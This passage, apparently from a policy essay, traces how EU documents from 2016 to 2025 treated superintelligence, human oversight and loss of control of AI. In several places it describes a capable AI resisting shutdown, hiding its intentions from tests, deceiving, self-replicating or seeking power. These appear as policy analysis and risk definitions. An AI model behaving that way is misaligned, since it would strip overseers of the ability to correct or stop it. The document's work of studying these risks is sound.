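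Häggström had warned STOA about a machine that starts with a slightly wrong goal and prevents anyone from changing it, whereas the group's footnote describes one that starts with the right goal and loses it. These concerns partly conflict, because a machine that protects its goal would try to build successors that share it. But it might fail at this, as its human designers might, and people would then face a powerful machine whose goals differed from theirs. The footnote mentions the loss of alignment but not human survival, so it is milder than the warning Parliament had cut.

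The members could not agree on how serious any of the five concerns were, and a note at the start of the list mentions "lively discussions" about this. A second note, directly above the longer-term passage, describes that passage as "highly controversial" and invites the public to comment.

### What the final guidelines kept

The group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It had cut back its discussion of long-term risks, but the guidelines still contain a paragraph headed "Potential longer-term concerns", which calls for regular assessments of the subject. A footnote to that paragraph mentions superintelligence. Klöver and Fanta incorrectly wrote that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", and others have repeated the claim. Klöver and Fanta did quote the footnote, as the last trace of the old section.

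| Element | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | First chapter, after the ethical principles | After all three chapters, among examples |
| Current AI | Domain-specific, with targets that experts must specify | Almost the same words |
| Status of the concerns | People can identify them, though they are speculative | People can hypothesise about them |
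| Odds and stakes | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| Examples | Three, each with an explanation | One list of names in a footnote, with no explanations |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in mind and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |
| Disagreement | No agreement on how far the areas raise concerns | Some accept the examples, "many others" find them unrealistic |

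The most serious loss is the explanation of how a self-improving AI might stop sharing human values. Someone who reads only the final version learns that some people worry about superintelligence and that many others think the worry unrealistic, but not why anyone worries. That is a poor basis for the regular assessments the group wanted. The group also did not specify who should carry out the assessments, how often, or what anyone should do if the results were alarming.

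The final version of the passage uses stronger vocabulary. It adds "super-intelligence", a word that neither Parliament's resolution nor the Commission's strategy had used. "Long-term" and "general intelligence" appear in both versions. Neither version uses "surpass", "existential" or "loss of control".

Metzinger criticised the result as harshly as Klöver and Fanta did, but not always in the same way. In an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*), he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and wrote that they "ignore long-term risks". The last claim is an exaggeration, since a paragraph on those risks survived. Another passage, which Häggström (2019) quoted on his blog, is closer to the truth. In it, Metzinger complained that the group had destroyed the "genuine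 normative substance" on long-term risks, meaning that the guidelines still mentioned the subject but no longer required much of anyone.

Häggström shared his disappointment because none of the text the two men had worked on together towards the end of the process made it into the final version of the guidelines.

### Who wanted the passage out

The public consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Smuha wrote that the comments contradicted each other on some subjects, and that the "most blatant example" was whether and how the guidelines should discuss artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents. She added that the group was divided in the same way as the public.

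No one seems to have published a count of how many people took each side. The Commission published the comments of everyone who consented, so someone could still count them, but people who answer a consultation about AI ethics are not a random sample of Europeans.

Some replies were about the tone of the whole draft. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that generally opposes strict regulation of technology, thought that a negative tone might put students off careers in AI, and that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". Smuha reports that other commenters found the draft too optimistic.

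The public was divided, so the members had to settle the matter among themselves, and they had little time. According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, on 14 February, less than two weeks after the consultation closed, the group was apparently aiming for consensus on the first two chapters, including the one with the longer-term passage. The members were to hand over the finished guidelines on 20 March.

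According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics in the group, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in. Floridi probably objected because he thought the passage was nonsense and did not want his name on it, rather than for commercial reasons. Klöver and Fanta mentioned that he had recently wanted to join an ethics board at Google, but he had argued in print against the idea of true AI long before that.

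This complicates Metzinger's account, which mainly blames industry. Companies may well have been glad to see the passage shortened, and the chair, who needed a consensus, had an obvious reason to give way to two prominent ethicists. But the only members anyone has named as threatening to resign over it came from universities. Häggström endorsed Metzinger's call to take the debate "out of the hands of industry" and return it to universities and civil society, but did not mention that academics had been on both sides of this dispute.

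The surviving footnote looks like a compromise to keep everyone involved. It still names the concerns of Metzinger's side but adds, for the sceptics, that many people found them unrealistic.

### The red lines

Industry had a much clearer part in a related dispute over "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online clothes shop Zalando, had the task of defining them. They held several workshops. Their list, as Klöver and Fanta reported it, included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. In his op-ed, Metzinger also mentioned AI that people can no longer understand and control.

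By his account, Ala-Pietilä gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Representatives of industry, along with other members who wanted a positive vision of AI, then insisted on removing the term "red lines" too. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told Klöver and Fanta much the same. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term was removed.

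The documents support at least the outline of this. The law firm Freshfields noted that an earlier, leaked draft listed "Red Lines for the application of AI", which "should not happen on EU-territory". The draft published in December had "critical concerns" instead. The group therefore made the change before the consultation began, so public comments cannot have been the reason.

The new wording was much softer. On autonomous weapons, for example, the group supported Parliament's call for a common legal position but also observed that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. Weapons, scoring, facial recognition and disguised AI kept their own headings, but AI that people can no longer control did not. The footnote on self-improving AI, which came closest to that subject, had been removed by April.

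The red line on control would have been the hardest to write. The word "understand" is difficult because nobody fully understood the large neural networks that companies were already using in 2018, so a strict reading might have banned much of modern AI. "Control" is easier to defend, since few people would openly argue for deploying a machine that nobody can stop. A narrower ban on uncontrollable systems might have been workable, but somebody would still have had to decide how to test whether a system could be controlled.

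Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment when Klöver and Fanta asked her, and Ala-Pietilä does not seem to have answered Metzinger in public. What they did can reasonably be defended, because the guidelines were voluntary and a "non-negotiable" rule in them would have bound nobody. The group also had a second document to write, in which it could ask governments for actual bans. The draft also states that the guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and should not deter it.

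Metzinger's claim that nothing non-negotiable remained is also slightly too strong. He concedes in his slides that some situations may have no ethically acceptable trade-off. Under the final guidelines, work on a system should not go ahead in that form when this happens, and human dignity may not be balanced against other interests. These limits are real but very abstract, and a company could easily persuade itself that its product did not cross them.

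Metzinger called the exercise "ethics washing", meaning that ethical debates were organised to delay or replace regulation. He made the same charge to university leaders in Paris that April and, as Times Higher Education reported, added that technology companies were paying for academic research to create an illusion of action. In the op-ed he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

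His view of "trustworthy AI" later softened. In 2019 he had called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy, and dismissed it as a story for developing future markets. A year later, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, asked in Der Tagesspiegel whether its ethicists had been a fig leaf, but praised the Commission for keeping the ideal of trustworthiness. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine about universities, he said the basic European idea was exactly right and hoped that ethical AI might give Europe an advantage over competitors in China and Silicon Valley.

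### Human oversight in place of long-term risk

The guidelines cover the control of ordinary AI systems in more detail. The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, with human oversight fourth. The final version has seven, and "human agency and oversight" comes first. The group considered all seven equally important, although the new order seems to give oversight more prominence.

The final guidelines describe three arrangements for human oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group admitted is often neither possible nor desirable. A human "on the loop" takes part in designing the system and monitors it while it runs. A human "in command" oversees its wider effects and decides whether and when to use it. Muller's opinion had used "in command" for a much broader principle, human control over machines in general.

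How much oversight a system needs depends on what it is for. The group gave the example that a program that recommends songs needs less care than one that recommends medical treatment. In the draft, the group called for more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy. In the final version, it called for more testing and governance for systems over which people can exercise less oversight.

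A sliding scale that lets a company make up for weak human control with more tests is sensible for a medical program. Metzinger's red line, by contrast, would have ruled out systems that nobody could control, however many tests they had passed. The scale assumes that the tests are informative, which they might not be if a very capable machine hid its intentions, as Häggström feared.

The third chapter of the final guidelines is a trial list of questions for developers, including whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Parliament had wanted kill switches in 2017 for much the same reason. A stop button is useful against a malfunctioning robot arm, but the deleted footnote might have led a reader to ask whether it would work against a machine that preferred not to be stopped.

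### The group's later work

The group published its policy and investment recommendations on 26 June 2019. Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl, who had disagreed about the red lines, shared responsibility for the drafting, which Pachl had expected to be difficult. Smuha mentions a proposal for a single European market in trustworthy AI. The members also asked for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI. One of Metzinger's red lines had thus returned, less than three months after the guidelines, in a document addressed to lawmakers. This gives some support to the view that the guidelines had been the wrong place for bans.

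The red line on control was not similarly restored. The recommendations that drew attention at the time were about scoring, surveillance and investment, and the members were no closer to resolving their disagreement about advanced AI in June than they had been in April.

In July 2020, after companies and other organisations had tried out the questions from the guidelines, the group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The European Commission presents it as a practical tool to help developers apply the seven requirements. It keeps the question about a stop button. Other questions cover what extra control measures developers have taken if their system learns by itself or acts autonomously, and whether users might become attached to the system or rely on it too much. Delvaux had often raised this last worry about care robots.

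These are questions for a developer about a single product. The regular assessments that the group had called for in 2019 would have to cover the direction of AI as a whole. A company filling in a form about its own chatbot or medical scanner could not be expected to provide them.

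## The White Paper and the AI Act proposal of 2021

When the Commission moved from voluntary guidelines to legislation, it kept the expert group's seven requirements but dropped the paragraph on longer-term concerns. Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, had promised a law on AI. Her Commission first published a White Paper that set out options and asked for comments, then proposed a regulation fourteen months later.

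Neither document discusses AI that surpasses people. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of 19 February 2020 contains none of the terms "surpass", "superintelligence", "general intelligence", "long-term", "existential" or "loss of control". The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* of 21 April 2021 contains only one of these terms, "long term", in a heading of the standard budget form at the end. It also contains the words "general purpose", but they refer to governments that score their citizens for general purposes.

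Commission staff assessed the problem and possible remedies in an impact assessment accompanying the proposal. Its summary, *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI "an emerging general-purpose technology", meaning that AI has many uses across the economy, as electricity does, rather than that a single system might be able to do most things. The opening statement of the problem concerns risks to safety, security and fundamental rights, and contains none of the six terms.

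### The White Paper's two tests

The White Paper proposed new duties only for "high-risk" uses of AI, which it suggested identifying by two tests. The use had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use had to be risky too. A hospital's appointment system would meet the first test but not the second, because a scheduling error rarely injures anyone. Using AI for recruitment, or to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, would count as high-risk in any sector.

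A very capable general system would have been hard to classify under these tests, because it does not belong to a sector. The Commission probably did not consider the case. It wanted to limit changes in the law to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist", and loss of control met neither condition in 2020. Experts disagreed about whether the problem was real, and those who thought it was did not claim to have solved it.

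In a passage on defining AI, the European Commission also wrote that humans "determine and programme the goals" for which an AI system should optimise. This was a fair description of most AI at the time, but it left out the goals that Häggström expected a very capable machine to adopt without anyone programming them, such as staying switched on. The Commission was only defining AI and may not have meant to take a side, but someone who took the sentence literally would see little reason to worry about control.

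The public consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 160 from civil society. Most respondents supported risk-based rules, and most of those who commented on the definition of AI wanted a narrow and precise one.

The Commission then compared five options, ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. None of them classified systems by capability. The broadest would have covered general systems whatever their purpose, along with simple tools such as spam filters. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, mainly to keep costs down.

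### Where a general system falls out

Under the proposal, a company would have had to answer a series of questions about its AI system to find out which duties applied. Suppose a company in 2021 wanted to sell Europeans a system that could write software, answer questions about law and chemistry, and operate other computer programs, all better than most people. The company called it a general assistant and declared no particular use for it.

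No such system existed then, but the idea was plausible. OpenAI had begun offering its language model GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Developers were already using it for many different tasks, with mixed results.

| Question | What the Commission proposed | The general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Software built with listed techniques that produces outputs for objectives people define | Yes |
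| Is the practice banned? | Four bans, on two kinds of manipulation, social scoring and live biometric identification | No |
| Is it high-risk? | Part of certain regulated products, or meant for a listed use | No |
| Does it deal with people? | The provider must make sure they know it is a machine | Yes |
| Is it anything else? | Voluntary codes of conduct | Only if the company wishes |

The assistant would clearly count as an AI system under the 2021 proposal. It uses machine learning, which was one of the listed techniques, and it produces text and decisions to meet objectives that its users give it. The proposal did not cover military systems.

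The bans covered subliminal techniques that cause harm, the harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police in public places, with several exceptions. Some of these resemble the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn up for the expert group. The proposal partially banned scoring and facial recognition, and instead of banning AI in disguise, it introduced a duty to inform people. It did not adopt the red line on AI that people can no longer understand and control, so the assistant would not have been banned at this stage even if its makers did not understand how it worked.

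Under the 2021 AI Act proposal, a system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law already required an outside body to check that product. Or it could be intended for a use listed in an annex, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and the courts and democratic processes.

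Whether a system was meant for a listed use depended on its intended purpose, which the European Commission defined as the use "for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents were the evidence of that purpose. The maker of the general assistant had not mentioned any of the eight areas, so the assistant was not high-risk, even though it was foreseeable that employers would use it to sort job applications. The proposal required providers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only if their systems were already classed as high-risk.

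An employer who built a recruitment tool on the assistant and put it into service under its own name would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have had to show, for example, that the training data were relevant, representative and free of errors, although it had probably never seen them. The Commission addressed this in Recital 60, under which suppliers of "pre-trained models" and other components "should cooperate, as appropriate", but no article made this a duty. As with Recital P, the passage closest to the subject was in a recital, which is not binding.

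The Commission could not easily have corrected the omission later. The proposal would have let it add new uses to the annex, but only within the eight areas, and only if they were at least as risky as the uses already there. A system that was dangerous because it was good at everything did not fit any of the areas, so Parliament and the Council would have had to amend the law to cover it.

On the fourth question, the assistant talks to people, so its maker would have had to ensure that they knew they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious. This would have been the maker's main duty specific to AI, even though the assistant is more capable than most of its customers.

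Such a system would still have faced some regulation, because Article 67 would have let national authorities order a company to fix or withdraw any AI system that threatened health, safety or fundamental rights, even if it complied with every rule. However, an authority would normally have used this power after a product was on sale and there was reason for concern, and a company can only withdraw a system that it still controls.

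The law would also have applied rather late in a system's life, when a company put the system on the EU market, put it into service there or used its output there. A company still training and testing a very capable system in California would have had no duties under it, although people might lose control of a system at that stage too.

### Article 14 and the person at the controls

Article 14 of the proposal, on human oversight, came closest to Parliament's demand for human control "at all times". It covered only high-risk systems, so it would not have applied to the general assistant, but for those systems it was much more demanding than anything in the 2017 resolution. A company that ignored it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

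Providers had to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively while they were in use. They could build the necessary measures into the system, leave measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. As far as the circumstances required, the people responsible for oversight had to be able to:

- understand fully what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
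- resist the temptation to trust its output automatically
- interpret that output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- intervene in its operation or stop it, for example with a "stop" button

For remote biometric identification, two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

These are good rules for a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, which was one of the listed uses. A loan officer who followed them could notice that the system was refusing applicants for no good reason, overrule it and have it switched off. But whether humanity can control AI also depends on things a loan officer can't see or change, such as whether the developer can correct the model on which thousands of these systems run, and whether companies that depend on AI could operate without it.

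The Commission also assumed that the stop button would work. That is a safe assumption for a loan program, but not for the much more capable machines that Recital I describes. A loan officer who followed Article 14 perfectly would learn nothing about such machines.

One sentence in the proposal does address a system that works against its operator. Recital 48 states that oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is a sensible precaution against the kind of machine Häggström described, although the European Commission was probably thinking of something like a driverless car that must stop in thick fog, an example from its White Paper. Article 14 does not repeat the requirement.

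### Why the Commission left it out

The Commission did not explain why it had ignored very capable general systems, just as it had not explained the gap in its 2018 strategy. The proposal suggests several possible reasons.

The legal basis is one explanation for why the proposal did not address superintelligence. The EU can only legislate where its treaties allow it to, and the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the internal market provision. It argued that member states were starting to write their own AI rules and that companies would face differing national rules. No member state was writing rules on superintelligence, so this argument did not apply to it. But the legal basis cannot be the whole explanation, because laws under Article 114 may also protect health and safety, and the AI Act that the EU eventually adopted regulates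 general-purpose models on the same legal basis.

A fuller explanation is that the Commission based the proposal on the EU's product-safety rules for machines, toys and medical devices, in which a manufacturer declares what a product is for, has it checked for that purpose and attaches a CE mark. This works for a lift because an inspector can test whether it carries people safely. An AI system that can do almost anything has no comparable list of things to test. The Commission's cost estimates also suggest that it had narrower systems in mind. It put the cost of an average high-risk system at around €170,000 and the added cost of complying with the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000. These figures are plausible for a program that ranks job applicants, but developers were already spending far more to train a large language model.

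This model explains why general systems were left out, since they had no declared purpose, but not why the Commission never discussed loss of control as a risk. The demand for evidence explains that better. According to the European Commission, the annex listed systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". Before adding a use, the Commission would have to consider whether it had already caused harm or significant concern, as shown by reports or documented allegations to national authorities, which nobody could have filed about superintelligence.

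The Commission was also under pressure to justify the rules it did propose. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its impact assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and approved a revised one only in March 2021. This was a bad time to propose adding a risk for which there was no data, although there is no evidence that anyone tried to do so.

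Requiring evidence of harm usually makes for better laws because it stops officials from regulating out of fear alone, but it works poorly for a harm that might be irreversible the first time it occurs. The expert group had tried to address this in 2019 by recommending regular assessments of long-term concerns, which would have required few resources. The proposal provides for regular reviews of the law, but the Commission singled out only two subjects for them: the resources of national authorities and the fines they impose.

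There is less evidence for lobbying. Companies had an interest in a short list of high-risk uses, and they got some of what they wanted. Business associations had favoured letting companies assess their own high-risk systems before sale, with official checks afterwards, and the Commission proposed this for most of the uses in the annex. But companies had no need to lobby against rules for general systems before April 2021, because nobody in the Commission had suggested any. Lobbying became more important once others proposed such rules.

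Parliament's 2017 resolution also gave the Commission no wording on loss of control to carry over. The Commission may not have looked at the resolution again. The proposal's explanatory memorandum begins its account of Parliament's work on AI in October 2020, whereas *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal, traces Parliament's position back to 2017. I doubt that keeping the full warning would have changed much, because it would have been a recital in an old resolution, with no request for action. The Commission dropped even the expert group's paragraph on long-term concerns, which was more recent, came from its own advisers and contained a concrete recommendation.

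The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of the product-safety model, which did not cover systems without an intended purpose, and the demand for evidence, which excluded unprecedented harms. Both choices were reasonable for the AI that companies were selling in 2020, and neither required anyone to decide that AI would never surpass people.

### The first objections

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter on AI research, responded to the proposal in August 2021. It argued that the Commission had assumed each system would have a single purpose, and that the law should also cover systems with many purposes.

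The Council of the European Union, which had to agree to the law, moved that autumn to confirm instead that makers of general purpose AI systems were exempt. Its *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which Slovenia drafted while it held the Council's rotating presidency, contains a new article on these systems. Under this article, selling such a system would not by itself bring a company under the regulation. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would count as its provider and take on the duties.

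This made the law clearer, and there is a case for placing responsibility on the company that decides to use AI for a purpose such as selecting students. But that company can only deal with risks that come from its own use. If the danger lies in what the underlying system can do, only the developer can find and fix it, and the developer would have had no duty to look for it.

### Parliament changes its mind

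Parliament had three good opportunities to repeat Recital P between 2019 and 2022, and it does not seem to have taken any of them.

In February 2019 Parliament adopted a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics. It was mostly about investment, skills, research and the use of AI in particular industries, and its warnings concerned malicious or negligent use by people. Its priorities were much the same as those of the Commission's 2018 strategy.

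The resolution of October 2020 on the ethics of AI was more ambitious. Parliament attached a full draft regulation, which the European Commission acknowledged when it published its own. Parliament's text required high-risk technologies to allow people to regain full control when necessary, including by altering or halting them. This requirement assumed that people could lose control, so it came closer to the deleted warning than Article 14 did. But Parliament also defined high risk by sector and by use or purpose, so the general assistant would probably not have counted as high-risk under its text either. The text did not connect the loss of control with AI that surpasses people.

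In May 2022, Parliament went further and argued against the idea in a resolution on AI in the digital age, which it adopted by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. According to the press text published by IEU Monitoring (2022), members thought the public debate should focus on the technology's "enormous potential to complement human labour". The resolution came from a special committee whose rapporteur was Axel Voss, who had proposed in 2016 to cut the warning and keep the forecast.

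In the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), the committee observed that many fears about AI rest on hypothetical concepts such as general AI, superintelligence and the singularity (a point after which AI improves faster than people can follow). It accepted that these might in theory lead to machines that outsmart people in many areas, but doubted whether such "speculative" AI could be achieved with existing technology and under the laws of science. It wanted legislators to address harms AI was already causing, such as racial and sex discrimination.

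This does not strictly contradict Recital P, since something can be both possible and doubtful, but Parliament was using the idea for the opposite purpose. In 2017 it cited the possibility that AI might surpass people as one reason for a resolution on robots, and in 2022 it cited that possibility as an example of what people should worry about less.

The appeal to the laws of science is also weak, because the human brain obeys those laws too, as Häggström had pointed out to Parliament's science panel. The committee's point about existing technology was stronger, because in 2022 nobody knew whether the methods behind systems such as GPT-3 would lead to general AI. Its point about discrimination was fair, though a legislature can deal with more than one problem at a time.

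Voss was more worried about the EU falling behind. He told the plenary that if the EU lost its chance to lead, it would be resigning itself to being a digital colony, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

The resolution came a year after the Commission's proposal, so it cannot have influenced the proposal. But it makes it hard to blame the Commission alone for omitting superintelligence. Parliament was about to start amending the AI Act and could have put the subject back, but by then most of its members had voted for a text that treated superintelligence as speculation.

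## Loss of control in EU law since 2023

In May 2022 Parliament treated superintelligence as speculation. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone with a web browser could use a single AI system to write essays, fix software and ask about the law. OpenAI had not declared a specific purpose for it, so it fell into the gap in the 2021 proposal.

The Council moved first, in December 2022, when it dropped the exemption Slovenia had drafted. It agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, with the details to be settled later.

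Parliament went further in its negotiating position, which contained new rules for "foundation models". Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, Parliament defined these as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition depended on how developers train a model and what it can do, and no longer on the maker's stated purpose.

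The rules were in a new Article 28b. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* points out that a foundation model would not have counted as high-risk by default, but its provider would have had separate duties. One was to give the model an appropriate level of "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily an AI lets people correct it. In 2017 Parliament had only demanded human control "at all times", but now it asked developers to build in corrigibility and test for it.

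On 13 September 2023, Commission President von der Leyen read Parliament a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI developers and academics had signed in May (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). The signatories wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. ANSA (2023) reports that von der Leyen also proposed a global panel on AI, similar to the one that assesses climate science.

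The statement von der Leyen quoted was blunter about the stakes than the sentence the Legal Affairs Committee had cut, which had put "perhaps" before the survival of the species. But it doesn't explain how extinction would happen. People might lose control of an AI, as in Draft Recital I, or somebody might use one to design a virus. She proposed no new rules, but Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that she urged the negotiators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The next round of talks was due on 2 October.

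### Systemic risk in the adopted AI Act

The negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had argued for leaving foundation models to codes of conduct. As a compromise, the Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts light duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and heavier ones on the few whose models carry "systemic risk".

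The Act's definition of systemic risk has three parts (Springlex, 2024). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

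High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares a model with other AI, whereas Recital P compared AI with human intellect. The newer test is much easier to apply, because nobody has to decide what "human intellectual capacity" means. But it also means that a model's legal classification would not change when it overtook people. A superintelligence would count as high-impact, as the most advanced models of 2024 already did.

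Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also uses a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10 to the power of 25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, suggests high-impact capabilities.

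Computing power is a crude measure. A company might find a way to train an equally dangerous model with less of it, and the Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it. The advantage of the measure is that a company can calculate it before the model exists, when the model's capabilities can't yet be determined.

Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules; and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The provider of the imaginary general assistant, who had almost no duties in 2021, would have all four if the model were powerful enough.

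### Recital 110 and the warning of 2016

None of these articles mentions losing control of an AI. The subject appears in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which explains what systemic risks are. According to the recital, such risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its autonomy and access to tools. The recital then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, beginning with deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a model does what people want.

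| | Draft Recital I, 2016 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI surpasses human intellectual capacity and people have not prepared | Models become more capable, more autonomous and more widely used |
| Timescale | Within a few decades | None; the risks can arise at any point in a model's life |
| Harm | Humanity's control, its destiny and "perhaps" its survival | Major accidents, and at worst a chain reaction affecting a city, a field of activity or a community |
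| Legal effect | None, and Parliament never adopted it | Not binding, but explains binding duties |

The largest substantive difference is in the scale of harm. The worst case in *Recital 110* might affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which is well short of the human species. A lawyer could perhaps read "community" to include everyone, although that is not its natural meaning.

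However, Recital 110 is more specific about how things might go wrong. It refers to models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to the self-improving AI in the footnote that the expert group deleted in 2019. It does not use the terms "surpass", "superintelligence", "general intelligence", "long-term", "existential" or "loss of control", but its phrase "issues of control" is plainly a milder name for loss of control.

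The legal difference between Recital P and Recital 110 matters most. Courts can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, and "systemic risk" is unclear. Suppose a company tested its model for bias and security flaws but never checked whether it would resist being switched off, and argued that the definition of systemic risk doesn't mention control. The Commission could cite Recital 110 in response. Nobody could have used Recital P this way, because no duty depended on it.

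### Where the wording came from

The wording of the 2024 law suggests a source other than the warning that Parliament cut in 2017.

In November 2023, a month before the final deal on the AI Act, governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the safety of advanced AI. Their joint declaration, which the EU signed, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears word for word in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

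Most of the rest of the list comes from the code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the declaration, as part of their Hiroshima Process. That code also refers to models "self-replicating" and to a chain reaction that might affect an entire city. The EU's drafters also copied its phrase "an entire domain activity", presumably a slip for "domain of activity". Some of the G7 list resembles the promises that AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. The "international approaches" mentioned in the recital are the G7 code and these promises.

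The 2016 draft shares almost no wording with Recital 110. Both contain the phrase "capacity to control", but Draft Recital I refers to humanity's capacity to control its creation, while Recital 110 refers to an AI's capacity to control physical systems.

The timing of Parliament's own position also suggests that the new models prompted the change. GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers, attributed the revised text to "the most recent technological developments", including generative AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Twelve members of Parliament working on the Act replied in April that some of the letter was alarmist but that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules for foundation models. Parliament's committees approved those rules on 11 May, 19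 days before the release of the extinction statement that von der Leyen later quoted, so that statement cannot have been the cause.

Hardly anyone was in a position to carry the 2017 warning forward. Delvaux left Parliament in 2019. Axel Voss remained and wrote the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the AI Act, but he had proposed ending Recital I before the warning. Someone may have mentioned the 2017 resolution during the months of closed negotiations, but this passage shows no trace of it.

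The warning and Recital 110 probably share a source, but Recital 110 doesn't seem to be based on the warning. Draft Recital I followed the order of Bostrom's argument, and Recital 110's idea of aligning AI with human intent comes from the same small group of researchers. The Future of Life Institute organised both the 2015 letter, which the drafters may have read, and the 2023 letter that members answered.

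### What the Code of Practice demands

Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that the Commission asked independent experts to write. The chairs of the groups behind its safety chapter describe the Code as "a voluntary tool" for meeting the Act's obligations, in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One of the chairs, Marietje Schaake, was a member of Parliament in 2016 and proposed deleting all of Recital I that year.

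The Code, unlike the 2021 proposal, explicitly names loss of control. It is one of four risks that a company must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the others as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include deception, self-replication, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals. These are nearly the same behaviours Häggström predicted in his essay for STOA. The Code requires the company to test the model it has, without requiring anyone to settle whether he or Bentley was right about superintelligence.

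A company that wants to release an agent that writes and runs software first has to decide what level of risk it would accept. It then has to assess what the model can do, such as copying itself to another server, and its propensities, or what it tends to do when it has the chance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that both capabilities and propensities count as sources of risk. If the risk is above the acceptable level, the company has to reduce it, for example by retraining the model, monitoring its actions or limiting who may use it, and then assess it again. It repeats these steps until the risk is acceptable.

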